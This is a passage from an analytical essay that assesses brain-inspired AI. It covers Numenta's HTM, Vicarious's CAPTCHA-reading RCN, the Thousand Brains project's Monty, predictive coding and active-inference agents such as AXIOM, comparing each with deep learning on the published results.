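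1. It activates the 40 columns that receive the most input and suppresses the others.
2. It checks whether any cells in those columns were already in a "predictive state". If so, only those cells fire. If a column has none, all 32 of its cells fire.
3. It puts some cells into a predictive state for the next step. Each cell has branches that receive signals from other cells in the layer. If more than 15 connections on one branch are active, the cell becomes ready to fire but does not fire yet.
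4. It adjusts the connections. If a cell was in a predictive state and then fired, the program strengthens the connections on the responsible branch that had been active and weakens the inactive ones. It also slightly weakens branches that made wrong predictions.

Suppose the network is trained on the sequences A-B-C-D and X-B-C-Y. Before training, C activates every cell in its columns. After training, C activates one set of cells when the sequence began with A and another when it began with X. The first set puts the cells for D into a predictive state, and the second does the same for Y. If the network receives B with no context, all the cells in B's columns fire, so it predicts both versions of C. It can hold several predictions at once because sparse patterns overlap so little that they remain distinguishable when superimposed.

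Each connection in HTM has a strength between 0 and 1 and carries a signal only above 0.5. A new connection starts at 0.21 and gains 0.1 each time the program reinforces it, so it begins to carry signals after three reinforcements. This learning is local because the change depends on activity in the cells at either end of the connection, whereas backpropagation has to send an error from the output back through the whole network. Brain cells have no obvious way to do that, which is one reason brain theorists find HTM attractive.

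### How well HTM worked

In 2015 and 2016, Numenta compared HTM with long short-term memory (LSTM), a type of neural network with an internal memory that was then the leading deep-learning method for sequences. Cui, Ahmad and Hawkins (2015), in *Continuous online sequence learning with an unsupervised neural network model*, fed both systems a continuous stream of symbols. Short sequences with fixed endings alternated with random symbols, and nothing marked where a sequence began. To predict the last symbol, a system had to remember how the sequence began.

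HTM and a periodically retrained LSTM both eventually made perfect predictions. HTM processed each symbol once, while the LSTM trained on its stored data many times. When the researchers then swapped the endings, HTM recovered quickly. So did an LSTM that updated after every symbol, although it had never reached perfect accuracy. The periodically retrained LSTM took much longer because its stored data mixed old endings with new ones. HTM also lost no accuracy when the researchers deleted up to 30 per cent of its cells.

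Cui and colleagues then used real data to predict demand for New York taxis two and a half hours ahead. HTM and LSTM had similar errors, and both did much better than three other methods. When the researchers altered the data to cut weekday morning demand by 20 per cent and raise night demand by the same amount, HTM adapted in about two weeks, while the LSTM took much longer. The researchers had tuned the LSTM extensively by hand, whereas HTM kept its settings from the artificial task. But HTM was a much larger network, with 65,536 cells compared with the LSTM's 20 memory units. The comparison is good evidence that HTM could learn continuously, but weak evidence that deep learning could not have matched it at the time.

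The paper also reported weaknesses. When a symbol in a sequence was replaced with a random one, HTM lost track of context and its accuracy fell to about one half. On an artificial grammar, it scored 98.4 per cent, while the LSTM scored 100. The team had tested HTM only on simple streams of numbers or symbols and did not know whether it could handle speech or video. More importantly for Hawkins's theory, the experiments used a single region with no feedback from above, so they tested the "temporal memory" in the algorithm's name but not the hierarchy.

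Numenta also promoted HTM as a way to detect anomalies, such as an odd temperature reading before a machine breaks down. *Evaluating Real-time Anomaly Detection Algorithms* (Lavin and Ahmad, 2015) introduced the Numenta Anomaly Benchmark, which has 58 data files and gives extra credit for early detection. HTM scored 64.7 out of 100, ahead of detectors from Twitter (47.1) and Etsy (35.7), while random guesses scored 16.8. In one file, only HTM detected a subtle change in a machine's behaviour before it failed. Numenta had designed both the winning algorithm and the test, but it published the code and accepted rival entries. Another detector later took the lead, according to a forum post, *ARTime leading the Numenta anomally benchmark*.

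Wu and Keogh (2020), in *Current Time Series Anomaly Detection Benchmarks are Flawed*, cast doubt on what such scores mean. They showed that a single line of code could often find the labelled anomalies, for example by flagging any sudden jump above a fixed size. Such lines solved 316 of the 367 series in Yahoo's benchmark. They gave no count for Numenta's benchmark but wrote that most of its examples were just as easy. They also questioned Numenta's labels. The New York taxi file has five labelled anomalies, including Christmas and a blizzard, but they found at least seven other events that deserved a label, such as Independence Day and a protest march, so a detector that found those events would lose points for false alarms.

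Wu and Keogh accept that an algorithm may be useful even if its benchmark is poor, and their one-line solutions required a person to look at the data first. Their criticism of the taxi labels does not affect the earlier forecasts, which used passenger counts, not anomaly labels, but it does remove most of the reason to treat HTM's 17.6-point lead as evidence for a theory of the cortex. *Benchmarking Unsupervised Strategies for Anomaly Detection in Multivariate Time Series* (2025) repeats the criticism and adds that Wu and Keogh's replacement benchmark covers only one variable at a time.

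### The Recursive Cortical Network

Dileep George, who had co-founded Numenta with Hawkins, applied the idea of a cortical hierarchy to images at another company, Vicarious. Its Recursive Cortical Network (RCN) could read CAPTCHAs, the distorted text that websites used to check whether a visitor was human. Vicarious announced this in 2013, but according to Live Science's *Robot Cracks Those Curvy Captchas in Minutes*, critics wanted a peer-reviewed paper before they would accept it. George and colleagues published one, *A generative model for vision that trains with high data efficiency*, in *Science* in October 2017.

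RCN is a generative model, so it represents how an image could have been produced. It models an object's contour, or outline, separately from surface properties such as colour and texture. A network that learns them together may have trouble with a familiar shape in an unfamiliar material. *What can the brain teach us about building artificial intelligence?* (2019) gives the example of a banana made of blankets, which people recognise easily, and cites evidence that the visual cortex also represents contours and surfaces separately.

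To recognise a letter, RCN first works upwards, combining short edges into longer contours and contours into candidate letters. At each level, pooling nodes accept slightly shifted versions of the same feature, so the letter A can be wider or more crooked than the ones in training. Sideways connections keep neighbouring pieces of the outline aligned. RCN then works downwards, and *Projection* (2021) explains that this second pass tests the candidate letters against the image. If two letters overlap, the program can look for the combination that best explains all the visible lines. The two passes resemble Kurzweil's account of reading, although RCN is a specific algorithm whose results others can check.

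RCN learned from clean letters in a selection of fonts and did not need a large collection of distorted ones. George and colleagues, quoted by Simanaitis (2017), contrast this with a deep-learning system that required millions of labelled examples for one style of CAPTCHA. They also reported that RCN beat deep networks on a test of reading text in photographs while using 300 times less training data. *Going in circles is the way forward* (2020), a review of feedback in vision, calls RCN the first computer vision program to beat letter CAPTCHAs reliably.

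RCN needed less training data partly because it had built-in knowledge. Vicarious called this "scaffolding" and contrasted it with deep networks that learn almost everything from scratch. George told Live Science that evolution had given the brain a similar scaffold over millions of years. This is a reasonable defence, but the scaffolding complicates the comparison, because a deep network had to learn from examples that objects have continuous outlines, which was already built into RCN. By Chollet's definition of intelligence, which takes prior knowledge into account, the 300-fold figure overstates how much better RCN was at learning.

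The scaffolding may also explain why RCN did not spread. A model of outlines suits letters, but many things in photographs, such as fur, smoke and foliage, have no clear outline. To recognise these with RCN, engineers would have had to design more structure, whereas users of deep networks could add data and computing power, which were becoming cheaper. RCN also reaches an interpretation by exchanging messages between its parts, which suits graphics chips less well than a single pass through a deep network. It also came late, since most vision researchers had committed to deep learning by 2017. Computer Vision News (2018) praised the paper for going against the trend and building only on methods from before 2006. George has since moved to the non-profit Astera Institute, where he works on AGI.

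### Is the cortex really uniform?

The best evidence for Mountcastle's hypothesis comes from brains with unusual inputs. Cui and colleagues cite two examples. In people who have been blind from an early age, reading Braille by touch activates the primary visual cortex. When researchers rerouted nerve fibres from the eyes of newborn ferrets into the auditory pathway, the auditory cortex developed groups of cells that responded to lines at particular angles, as the visual cortex normally does.

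These results show that input strongly influences what a region of cortex does, but not that every region runs the same algorithm, since a region might contain several circuits and use whichever suits its input. The ferrets' auditory cortex was also an imperfect substitute for visual cortex, because its map of angles was less orderly than in a normal visual cortex.

Anatomy also gives some reason to doubt that the cortex is uniform. Neuroscientists have long divided it into dozens of areas by differences in their cells and layers. The layer that receives most of the sensory input is thick in the primary visual cortex but thin or almost absent in the primary motor cortex. Supporters of uniformity can treat these differences as adjustments to a common design, much as engineers use backpropagation to train differently shaped networks for images and speech. This is plausible, but it weakens the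 claim, because if the adjustments matter a lot, someone who discovered the common algorithm would still have most of the work to do.

RCN is an awkward case for the hypothesis. It is one of the better results from this tradition, but it relies on a distinction between contours and surfaces that George's team built in. That distinction makes sense for vision but has no obvious counterpart in hearing or language, and a believer in uniformity would want the system to learn it with a general rule.

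HTM's mechanism is at least biologically possible. *Sequence learning, prediction, and replay in networks of spiking neurons* (2021) rebuilt it from known properties of nerve cells, and the model could learn, predict and replay complex sequences. But the cortex may not actually use this mechanism. Overmann (2026), in *Creating Intelligence*, has revived the claim that one algorithm is enough, and proposes that the neocortex and the cerebellum both match sparse patterns by looking for shared elements. He argues that the shortness of his program, about 50 lines, strongly indicates that it is biologically plausible. That seems too strong, because many short programs learn patterns and at most a few of them can describe the brain.

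### Does pattern recognition explain thought?

Gary Marcus, a psychologist at New York University, argued in a 2012 review of Kurzweil's book for *The New Yorker* that only the theory's name was new. He said the theory followed the spirit of the neocognitron, a layered model of vision from 1980, and strongly resembled HTM. Ari Schulman, in a review that The New Atlantis summarised, similarly called it a minor variation on ideas Kurzweil had used in text recognition decades earlier. Marcus also wanted a working program as proof, and pointed out that many programs of this general type already existed and often performed poorly. He thinks the mind is a "kluge", a clumsy assembly of parts that works well enough, a view he discussed in the interview *Gary Marcus on AI* (Danaylov, 2012).

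Marcus's point about performance soon lost much of its force. That same autumn, a deep network won the ImageNet competition by a wide margin, and deep networks went on to succeed in speech, translation and much else. They are also hierarchies of learned patterns. In an image classifier, the lower layers typically respond to edges and textures, and the higher ones to parts of objects and whole objects. Kurzweil deserves some credit for betting on a general-purpose hierarchy that learns, but he was unimpressed by neural networks and wrongly expected hidden Markov models to be the way to build it.

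This success also makes hierarchy a poor reason to prefer a brain-inspired design, since competing designs are hierarchical too. Brain-inspired designs still differ in more specific ways, such as local learning, downward signals and sideways connections, and researchers can test each of these separately. *Going in circles is the way forward* describes a network with sideways connections that matched leading one-way networks at tracing contours, with far fewer adjustable parameters. This supports a much narrower claim than Kurzweil's, that one feature of the cortex is useful for one task.

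The philosopher Colin McGinn raised a deeper objection, that pattern recognition explains perception but not reasoning, imagination or intention. In Soar's water-jug puzzle, for example, which requires planning, an agent that has already learned which jug to fill only has to recognise that both are empty, but a beginner has to search for the answer. Recognition therefore explains the expert's quick response better than it explains how the beginner finds the plan.

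A defender could reply that a good plan is also a pattern, which a high enough level of the hierarchy would recognise, but this doesn't explain where the candidate plans come from. If "pattern" can mean any regularity, including "a plan that will work", the theory renames planning without explaining it. The computer scientist Simson Garfinkel objected on similar grounds that Kurzweil's account was untestable and therefore not a theory.

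The builders of these systems also seem to have needed more than a hierarchy of pattern recognisers. Kurzweil's design includes a separate "critical thinking module" to look for contradictions among the patterns. Vicarious developed another model for acting, the Schema Network, which predicts how the properties of objects will change. It complemented RCN, which could identify objects but could not choose what to do with them. According to *The Construction of Reality in an AI* (2023), the Schema Network's developers reported that it learned more efficiently than a standard reinforcement learner and transferred better to new situations.

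Language models are the best evidence for Kurzweil's view. They learn patterns in text, but they can work through a proof or debug a program, which is more than one would expect from McGinn's division between perception and reasoning. However, they do this by generating many intermediate steps and feeding each one back in as input, and developers use reinforcement learning to reward the sequences that reach a correct answer. The learned patterns supply candidate steps, and this repeated feedback and the rewards help turn them into a solution.

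## Can a machine learn the way cortical columns are thought to learn?

Hierarchical Temporal Memory could predict the next item in a stream of data, but it had no control over what it sensed. People can change much of what they sense by moving an eye or a fingertip. Hawkins made movement central to his later theory of the cortex, presented in *A Thousand Brains* (2021). A non-profit called the Thousand Brains Project is now building AI systems based on the theory.

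### The Thousand Brains theory

In the Thousand Brains theory, each cortical column does much more than a single recogniser in Kurzweil's hierarchy. *The Generalist Brain Module* (2025), a paper on networks built from repeated modules, explains that each column can model complete objects, and that the columns communicate to reach a consensus about what they are sensing. The brain would then have many models of the same object, such as a mug, in columns that receive input from different fingertips or different parts of the retina.

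A column's input comes from a tiny patch of skin or retina, so it needs a way to fit its sensations together. According to the theory, it uses a reference frame, a coordinate system attached to the object. As a finger slides up a mug, the column keeps track of its location in this frame by adding up the movements, and it stores each sensation with the location where it occurred. The column can then use this map to predict what the finger will feel after a movement it has never made.

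Hawkins based this idea on grid cells, which help animals track their location. Neuroscientists found these cells next to the hippocampus, a structure important for memory and navigation. Hawkins proposes that evolution adapted this navigation system and repeated it throughout the neocortex, so that people use the same mechanism to model mugs, languages and mathematics.

### How Monty recognises a mug

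Monty, the first program based on the theory, is named after Mountcastle. *Thousand-Brains Systems* (Leadholm, Clay and colleagues, 2025) describes its three types of component. Sensor modules convert raw data into a standard message. Learning modules, which correspond to cortical columns, build models of objects and use them for recognition. A motor system moves the sensors. Every message contains a location and an orientation in shared coordinates, plus optional features such as colour. This format, called the Cortical Messaging Protocol, allows engineers to add a new kind of sensor without redesigning the learning modules.

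To teach Monty an object, the researchers gave it the object's name and orientation and let it scan the surface. The resulting model is a set of points, each with a location, a surface orientation and features such as colour. Suppose Monty has learned a mug 10 centimetres tall and a soup can of similar width, and its sensor then touches the side of the mug.

1. The sensor module reports where the patch is, which way the surface faces, how it curves, and its colour.
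2. The learning module creates hypotheses. Each one consists of an object, a rotation, a location on the object and an evidence score. A wall that curves horizontally but not vertically could belong to an upright mug, an upside-down mug or the can. Monty calculates which rotations would fit, so it can consider angles it has never seen.
3. The sensor moves, and the module updates the location in each hypothesis:

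   new location = old location + *R*⁻¹*v*

Here *v* is the movement in the shared coordinates, and *R*⁻¹ reverses the object's supposed rotation. If the sensor started halfway up the mug and rose 4 centimetres, it is now 9 centimetres from the base of an upright mug, but 1 centimetre from the base of an upside-down one.
4. The module compares the new sensation with the points stored near each location. A surface with the expected orientation raises the evidence score, and a mismatch lowers it. The right colour can also raise the score, but the wrong colour cannot lower it.
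5. If the mug and the can are still the leading candidates, the module overlays their models and finds the point on the mug farthest from any point on the can. This point is on the handle, so the module signals the motor system to move the sensor there.
6. The sensor detects the handle, and the evidence for the can falls. Monty stops when one hypothesis leads all the others by a set margin. If several rotations of the same object remain indistinguishable, it reports that the object is symmetrical. After 500 steps without a decision, it gives its best guess.

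One learning module is enough for this, but several can work faster by voting. Suppose one module's hypothesis puts its sensor on the mug's rim. The module uses the distance and direction to a second sensor to calculate where on the mug that sensor should be. Its vote strengthens the second module's hypothesis only if that hypothesis puts the second sensor at the same place on the mug. In tests with a grid of visual patches, adding modules greatly reduced the number of steps, with about the same accuracy.

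Monty contains no simulated nerve cells. The Thousand Brains Project's *FAQ* explains that the team left out grid cells and Hierarchical Temporal Memory to keep the program easy to understand and change. It also acknowledges that Monty closely resembles particle filters, which robots use to work out where they are on a map. A particle filter maintains many guesses about the robot's position and updates them as it moves, and Monty does the same on the surface of an object. Monty's success is therefore partly due to a proven robotics method, whether or not the cortex uses anything similar.

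### What the experiments found

Leadholm and colleagues tested Monty on 77 household objects from YCB, a standard robotics research dataset. The objects appeared one at a time in a simulator, and in most experiments Monty had learned each from 14 angles, matching the faces and corners of a cube. The simulated camera measured depth as well as colour. The table gives the results of the main test, in which the sensor could jump to informative places such as a handle.

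| Condition | Correct object | Median rotation error |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar rotations | 98.6% | 0° |
| Noise in the sensor data | 95.1% | 3° |
| New rotations | 93.0% | 4.5° |
| Noise and new rotations | 88.1% | 6° |
| Noise, new rotations and every surface the same blue | 73.1% | 7° |

The noise included random location errors with a standard deviation of 2 millimetres. For symmetrical objects, the researchers measured the error from whichever of the indistinguishable rotations was closest to the truth. This is reasonable because a plain bowl looks the same however far it has turned around its axis, and they checked that these rotations produced nearly identical shapes.

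The result with blue surfaces suggests that Monty relies mainly on shape, whereas deep networks often rely on texture. The researchers compared Monty's evidence scores for ten objects and found that cutlery, boxes and cups formed separate groups, with a yellow cup far from a yellow sugar box. But the designers had built in this preference for shape by not letting a wrong colour count against a hypothesis, so Monty did not have to learn it.

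Planned movements made less difference than the theory might suggest. In one test, a finger-like sensor that followed edges and curves was already 95.6 per cent accurate. Adding jumps to informative places raised accuracy to 96.4 per cent and cut the median number of steps from 30 to 28. Leadholm and colleagues expect planned movements to matter more on harder tasks, which is plausible but would need a harder test to confirm.

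Monty's ability to learn from little data is more impressive. After a single view of each object, it correctly identified about half of the objects at new angles, compared with 1.3 per cent for random guessing. After eight views it reached 88 per cent. It was much worse at judging orientation with so few views, with a mean error of 46 degrees, compared with an average of about 126 degrees for random guesses about an object with no symmetry.

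Another experiment tested continual learning, the ability to learn new things without losing old ones. Monty learned the 77 objects one after another, without returning to earlier ones. Its accuracy on everything learned so far declined only slightly, mainly because similar objects became easier to confuse. A deep network trained in the same order suffered catastrophic forgetting, in which changing the weights for a new task destroys what the network learned earlier.

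### Was the comparison with deep learning fair?

The deep networks were vision transformers, which divide an image into small squares and learn how the squares relate. One had already trained on 14 million photographs, and another started from random weights. Both then trained on images of the 77 objects from the same angles that Monty had seen. The pretrained network matched Monty at naming objects but was worse at judging their orientation. The network without pretraining scored about 30 per cent after one view of each object, compared with 50 per cent for Monty. A third version, which saw each training image only once, never did much better than chance.

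The researchers favoured the networks in some ways. They tuned the networks extensively and gave them an image of the whole visible side of an object, while Monty had to move a small patch across it. They also did not let Monty move around the object or jump to informative places, which removed one of its main advantages.

But Monty had a bigger advantage in its built-in knowledge of space. It started with three-dimensional coordinates, formulas for rotation and a sensor module that calculates how a surface curves. The networks had to learn all this from about a thousand pictures, and the pretrained one had previously learned from colour photographs without depth. The researchers did not enlarge the training set with altered copies of the images, a common way to help a network learn from few examples, because they wanted Monty and the networks to receive the same data. Vicarious's letter-reading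 program had a similar advantage over deep networks.

A robotics program with the same built-in geometry would have been a better comparison. Leadholm and colleagues identify a 2014 system by Browatzki and colleagues as the closest to their own. It used a particle filter to recognise objects that a humanoid robot turned in its hand. Leadholm and colleagues explain how Monty differs, for example in judging rotation and combining several sensors, but did not test the two systems against each other. Such a test would have helped to show what columns and voting add beyond what any program with a map of each object can do.

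The continual-learning test has a similar problem. Monty opens a new model for each object and adds points to it, so learning a spoon leaves the mug's model untouched. Leadholm and colleagues answer the complaint that Monty simply uses more memory by noting that it has about 4 million parameters, compared with the network's 86 million, and that an earlier system with fixed capacity also resisted forgetting. However, researchers could also freeze a pretrained network and store its output for each labelled object, which would avoid most forgetting because the weights would never change. The comparison instead used ordinary retraining, which is known to fail when examples arrive one category at a time. The test is relevant because animals often learn that way, but it covers only one method of training a deep network.

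Leadholm and colleagues estimate that Monty needed 528 million times fewer arithmetic operations to learn than the pretrained network. This estimate counts all the computation used in pretraining toward learning 77 objects, though the same network could serve many other tasks. The paper misprints the ratio for the network trained from scratch, but the numbers of images and training rounds imply that Monty needed about 34,000 times fewer operations than that network, and Monty was also more accurate. During recognition, however, Monty's workload grows in proportion to the number of objects it has learned. With 77,000 objects it would do about a thousand times as much work, unless the team finds a way to merge models or share their parts.

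Leadholm and colleagues wrote that their main purpose was not to prove Monty superior to all other learning systems. The Thousand Brains Project was less cautious in its forum post *Major Milestone Alert*, which said that Monty "outperforms Vision Transformers". Monty did so on some of these tests, but this has not been established for vision in general.

### Composite objects, behaviours and real sensors

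The published tests used rigid objects that Monty could learn separately. A mug with a company logo is harder, because storing the logo again for every mug that carries it would waste memory. *The Thousand Brains Theory 2.0* (2025) uses connections between regions of the cortex to solve this. A lower column recognises the logo, and a higher column stores it as a single feature at a location on the mug. This restores a hierarchy to the theory, but both levels represent whole objects. In *Exploring Benchmarks for Hierarchical Learning and Compositional Object Models* (2025), the Thousand Brains Project team was still discussing how to test this, including the difficulties of using Omniglot, a collection of handwritten characters. The team's *Q2 Roadmap and Q1 Review* (2026) reported improvements in modelling composite objects.

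Many objects also change over time. To represent changes such as a stapler opening, the Thousand Brains Project's *Object Behaviors* proposes a second reference frame in each column, which stores changes at locations and their timing instead of fixed features. The two frames follow the same movements but are otherwise independent, so a system that learned how a stapler opens could recognise the same hinged motion in a laptop. This is a sensible way to reuse knowledge, but Monty implements only the static models so far, according to the same document.

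The team has also tried real ultrasound data, which suits the theory because an operator moves a probe and combines partial views. The Thousand Brains Project's *Improve Monty's Performance on Ultrasound* invites outside programmers to help and calls good performance from limited training data a major open challenge. Other work in early 2026 included a prototype connection to MuJoCo, a physics simulator used in robotics, and a method called burst sampling, which the project presented as a way to handle scenes with several objects.

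Most robotics developers have taken a different approach. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reports that large pretrained models have become the default for robot manipulation. A system based on a theory of movement and touch should be good at handling objects, so using Monty to control a robot would test the approach much better than further improving its accuracy on isolated household objects.

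### From mugs to general intelligence

In questions for the Thousand Brains Project's *Meet Monty 2026* (2025), people asked about the largest scale of Monty's training, when it would learn language, and how it would handle abstract thought. To scale Monty up, the project generally proposes adding more learning modules and combining known objects into larger ones. On language and abstract thought, the project argues in its FAQ that people represent languages, societies and mathematics in reference frames too. Hawkins suggests that a mathematician moves through a space of equations by applying operations to them.

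The FAQ expresses doubt that deep networks can reach the same goal. It argues that they mostly learn complicated mappings from inputs to outputs, which limits their ability to solve ARC-AGI. The first version of that benchmark is no longer a good example, because Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 97.5 per cent on it in July 2026, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's *Claude Opus 5*.

The main reason to expect Monty's approach to extend to abstract thought is a claim from neuroscience that the same columns handle both physical objects such as mugs and abstract subjects such as mathematics. Some indirect evidence supports this claim. A column can predict the next sensation much better if it takes movement into account, and columns throughout the cortex send signals to regions that control movement. Constantinescu and colleagues (2016) found signs of grid-like activity while people thought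 about birds whose necks and legs varied in length, as if these lengths were coordinates on a map. Some of this activity was in the prefrontal cortex, outside the hippocampal system. But a brain scan averages over huge numbers of cells, so it cannot show that each column has its own reference frame.

Nobody has directly observed a column's model of a whole object. Cells in the primary visual cortex are best known for responding to simple features such as edges, and the team admits it does not know exactly what "whole objects" columns there would model. It suggests that the edges are only the input to each column, and that slow learning makes the larger models hard to detect. Some people with damage to higher visual areas can no longer recognise objects by sight even though their primary visual cortex is intact, which would be surprising if its columns could recognise objects on their own.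 A defender could reply that these columns model smaller structures, or that other regions need to use their output, but either would mean that a single column can do less than proposed.

Monty could still be useful if the theory is wrong about the brain, since its algorithms do not depend on the anatomy. But the brain would then be no evidence that the algorithms can scale to general intelligence, and that evidence would have to come from Monty's own results. The hardest part may be finding the right reference frame. For a mug, the designers supplied three-dimensional space, and physical movement determines how the location changes. An argument about justice or a proof in algebra has no ready-made coordinates. According to the FAQ, the team is still working out how Monty could place the members of a new family on an abstract family tree, which is a much simpler problem than either.

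## Can a system become general by learning to predict what it senses?

A more general system than Monty would have to find its own way of representing whatever it encounters. Prediction is an attractive way to learn this because nobody has to label the data. A system can guess what its camera will show next, then compare the guess with what the camera actually shows. Language models learn from text in much the same way. Researchers who apply the idea to the senses disagree about whether the system should predict raw sensations or something more abstract, and about how it should use its predictions to act.

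### Predictive coding

Hawkins's idea that predictions travel down the cortex and errors travel up has an older mathematical form, predictive coding, which the neuroscientists Rajesh Rao and Dana Ballard published in 1999.

The smallest example has one unit with activity *z*. It predicts that the sensory input *x* will be *w* × *z*, where *w* is a weight, while the layer above predicts that *z* will be *m*. The "energy" *E* adds up the two squared errors:

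*E* = ½(*x* − *wz*)² + ½(*z* − *m*)²

Suppose that *x* = 4, *w* = 2 and *m* = 1.

1. The unit starts at *z* = 1, as the layer above predicts. It therefore predicts an input of 2, which is too low by 2.
2. The unit changes *z* to reduce *E*. The derivative of *E* with respect to *z* is −*w*(*x* − *wz*) + (*z* − *m*), which equals zero when *z* = (*m* + *wx*) / (1 + *w*²) = 9/5 = 1.8.
3. The unit now predicts an input of 3.6, so the remaining error is 0.4. The error does not fall to zero because *z* is already 0.8 above the value predicted from above, and the two errors pull it in opposite directions with equal force.
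4. The weight then changes in proportion to (*x* − *wz*) × *z* = 0.4 × 1.8 = 0.72. With a step size of 0.1, *w* rises from 2 to 2.072. If the same input returns, *z* settles at about 1.75 and the error is only about 0.36.

In this theory, perception is the quick change in *z* and learning is the slow change in *w*. The learning rule is local, like the one in Hierarchical Temporal Memory, because it needs only the error at one end of a connection and the activity at the other. Innocenti, Achour and Buckley (2025) explain in *μPC* that backpropagation, by contrast, cannot update a weight without information about all the weights between it and the output. Etter (2025) adds in *The brain as a blueprint* that backpropagation sends errors back through exact copies of the forward weights, although connections between brain cells generally carry signals in one direction.

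Predictive coding still partly has that second problem. In the example, the same weight *w* is used to send the prediction down and to multiply the error on its way back to *z*, so a brain would need two separate connections of matching strength. But the match may not have to be exact. Etter describes networks that learned surprisingly well with fixed, random feedback connections.

The main practical difficulty has been training deep networks. To classify images, Innocenti and colleagues fix one end of the network at the image and the other at the correct label, then let the layers in between settle before changing any weights. The predictions run from the image to the label, which suits classification but is the opposite of the direction in the theory of perception. When such networks are deep, signals fade or explode as they pass through the layers. The energy also resembles a long, narrow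 valley, so the activities take many steps to reach the bottom.

Innocenti and colleagues stopped signals from fading or exploding by multiplying each layer's contribution by a factor that depends on the network's width and depth. In a network of *L* layers with *N* units each, the factor for a hidden layer is 1/√(*NL*). They could then train networks of up to 128 layers, which they believe is deeper than anyone had managed with a local algorithm. The networks reached about 98 per cent accuracy on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, after five passes through the data, and about 89 per cent on Fashion-MNIST, a set of pictures of clothes. The researchers could also reuse learning rates chosen on an 8-layer network for one with 128 layers.

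Ordinary networks with only a few layers do about as well on these small grey images, so the experiments show that very deep predictive coding networks can learn, but not that the depth helps. The narrow valley also remains. The networks needed as many settling steps as they had hidden layers, and accuracy fell when the researchers allowed only one. Innocenti and colleagues left large datasets and transformers, the type of network behind language models, to future work. Innocenti's thesis, *Towards Scaling Deep Neural Networks with Predictive Coding* (2025), still describes the method as a first step towards more complex networks.

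Innocenti and colleagues also proved that, in a simplified linear network much wider than it is deep, their method initially makes the same weight changes as backpropagation. This is reassuring because backpropagation works, but the similarity also gives engineers less reason to switch. Predictive coding might still help explain the brain or run efficiently on unconventional hardware. Etter concludes that backpropagation remains the state of the art for training artificial networks, and that nobody knows precisely what learning rule the brain uses.

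### Active inference

A predictive coding network reduces its prediction errors by changing its own activity and weights. Karl Friston, a neuroscientist at University College London, argues that organisms also reduce their errors by acting. If you expect to feel a cup in your hand and don't, you can revise the expectation or reach for the cup. In his theory, called active inference, a movement begins as a prediction of how the body will feel, and the muscles then move the body to match the prediction.

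Friston proposes that perception and action both reduce a quantity called variational free energy:

*F* = −log *p*(*o*) + *D*[*q*(*s*), *p*(*s* | *o*)]

- *o* is what the organism observes, and *p*(*o*) is the probability that its internal model gave to that observation. The first term is called surprise, and is large when the observation was improbable.
- *s* is the hidden state of the world that caused the observation, and *q*(*s*) is the organism's current belief about it.
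- *p*(*s* | *o*) is the belief that would follow from the observation by the laws of probability. *D* measures how far the current belief is from it, and is never negative.

Perception reduces *D* by improving the belief. Only action can reduce the surprise, by changing what the organism observes. Suppose someone's model gives a probability of 0.9 to feeling warm and 0.1 to feeling cold. Feeling cold then has a surprise of about 2.3, compared with 0.1 for feeling warm. A person who feels cold can reduce the surprise by putting on a coat, but not by changing their belief about why the room is cold. If all the probabilities follow bell curves and the belief is a single best guess, *F* becomes a sum of squared errors like the *E* in the previous example, apart from constants.

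An active inference agent plans by comparing the expected free energy of different action sequences. It favours sequences that lead to observations it prefers, which in a game are rewards. It also gives a bonus, called information gain, to sequences that should teach it something. An agent that has never seen what a lever does therefore has a reason to pull it, even if it expects no reward.

Until recently, researchers had mostly applied active inference to small tasks with hand-designed models. Heins, Van de Maele and colleagues (2025), in *AXIOM*, tried to build a more flexible agent at Verses, a company where Friston was chief scientist. AXIOM learns video games from their pixels without a neural network or backpropagation. One part groups pixels into objects, and another sorts the objects into types. A third keeps a library of simple motions, such as falling and bouncing, and a fourth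 learns when an object switches from one motion to another or when a reward follows. AXIOM adds a new entry when no existing one fits its input. Every 500 frames it also tries to merge entries, so after a few misses it can learn that missing the ball anywhere along the bottom of the screen is bad.

The team designed ten simple games that people can learn within minutes and tested AXIOM on them. It compared AXIOM with two deep reinforcement learning agents known for needing little data: BBF, which has no world model, and DreamerV3, which learns one and trains inside it. Each agent had 10,000 steps to learn each game. The table gives the average total reward over ten runs, including the reward lost while learning.

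| Game | AXIOM | AXIOM without information gain | BBF | DreamerV3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aviate | −90 | −71 | −90 | −114 |
| Bounce | 27 | 8 | −1 | 14 |
| Cross | −68 | −7 | −48 | −27 |
| Drive | −49 | −32 | −37 | −45 |
| Explode | 180 | 190 | 101 | 35 |
| Fruits | 182 | 200 | 86 | 60 |
| Gold | 190 | 207 | −26 | −21 |
| Hunt | 206 | 216 | 4 | 6 |
| Impact | 189 | 181 | 122 | 168 |
| Jump | −55 | −43 | −96 | −55 |

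AXIOM had a very large lead in Gold and Hunt. It came last of the three in Cross and Drive by Heins and colleagues' own figures, although they write that it did at least as well as both rivals in every game. It had at most 1.6 million parameters, compared with 6.5 million for BBF and 420 million for DreamerV3. When the team changed the objects' colours halfway through a game, AXIOM's performance dipped slightly and then recovered.

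The results are weaker evidence for active inference than for AXIOM. The agent scored higher without information gain in eight of the ten games, although many of the differences are within the normal variation between runs. Exploration reduces reward early on, so it might have helped in a longer test. Merging mattered much more. Without it, the score fell from 190 to 45 in Gold and from 206 to 48 in Hunt. AXIOM apparently learned quickly because it was built on the assumption that the world consists of objects that move in simple ways and interact when they are close. Heins and colleagues acknowledge that they engineered these assumptions, and that the system would need to discover its own before it could handle Atari games or Minecraft. The two competing systems had to learn about objects from scratch, and those that had seemed to be playing at random after 10,000 steps improved with more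 practice.

A more basic criticism of the free-energy principle is that it can fit any behaviour. If organisms minimise surprise, it seems they should sit in a dark, quiet room. The usual reply is that people expect to eat, move around and meet others, so a dark room would soon become very surprising. This is coherent, but a theorist could equally say that someone who stayed in the room expected darkness. For any behaviour, some choice of *p*(*o*) makes its results unsurprising.

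Defenders of the free energy principle treat it as a mathematical framework, like the principle of least action in physics, and say that experiments should test the particular models built with it. Reinforcement learning is useful even though it is just as flexible, since any behaviour is optimal under some reward function. This seems a good defence of active inference as a way to build models. But it means that an engineer can learn very little from the principle alone about how to build a general intelligence, because what a system can do depends mostly on the choice of model.

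### Why LeCun predicts features instead of pixels

Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on deep learning and was Meta's chief AI scientist for many years. He agrees that an intelligent system must predict, but thinks it should not try to predict every detail. In 2022 he proposed the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), which predicts abstract features of what a camera will record.

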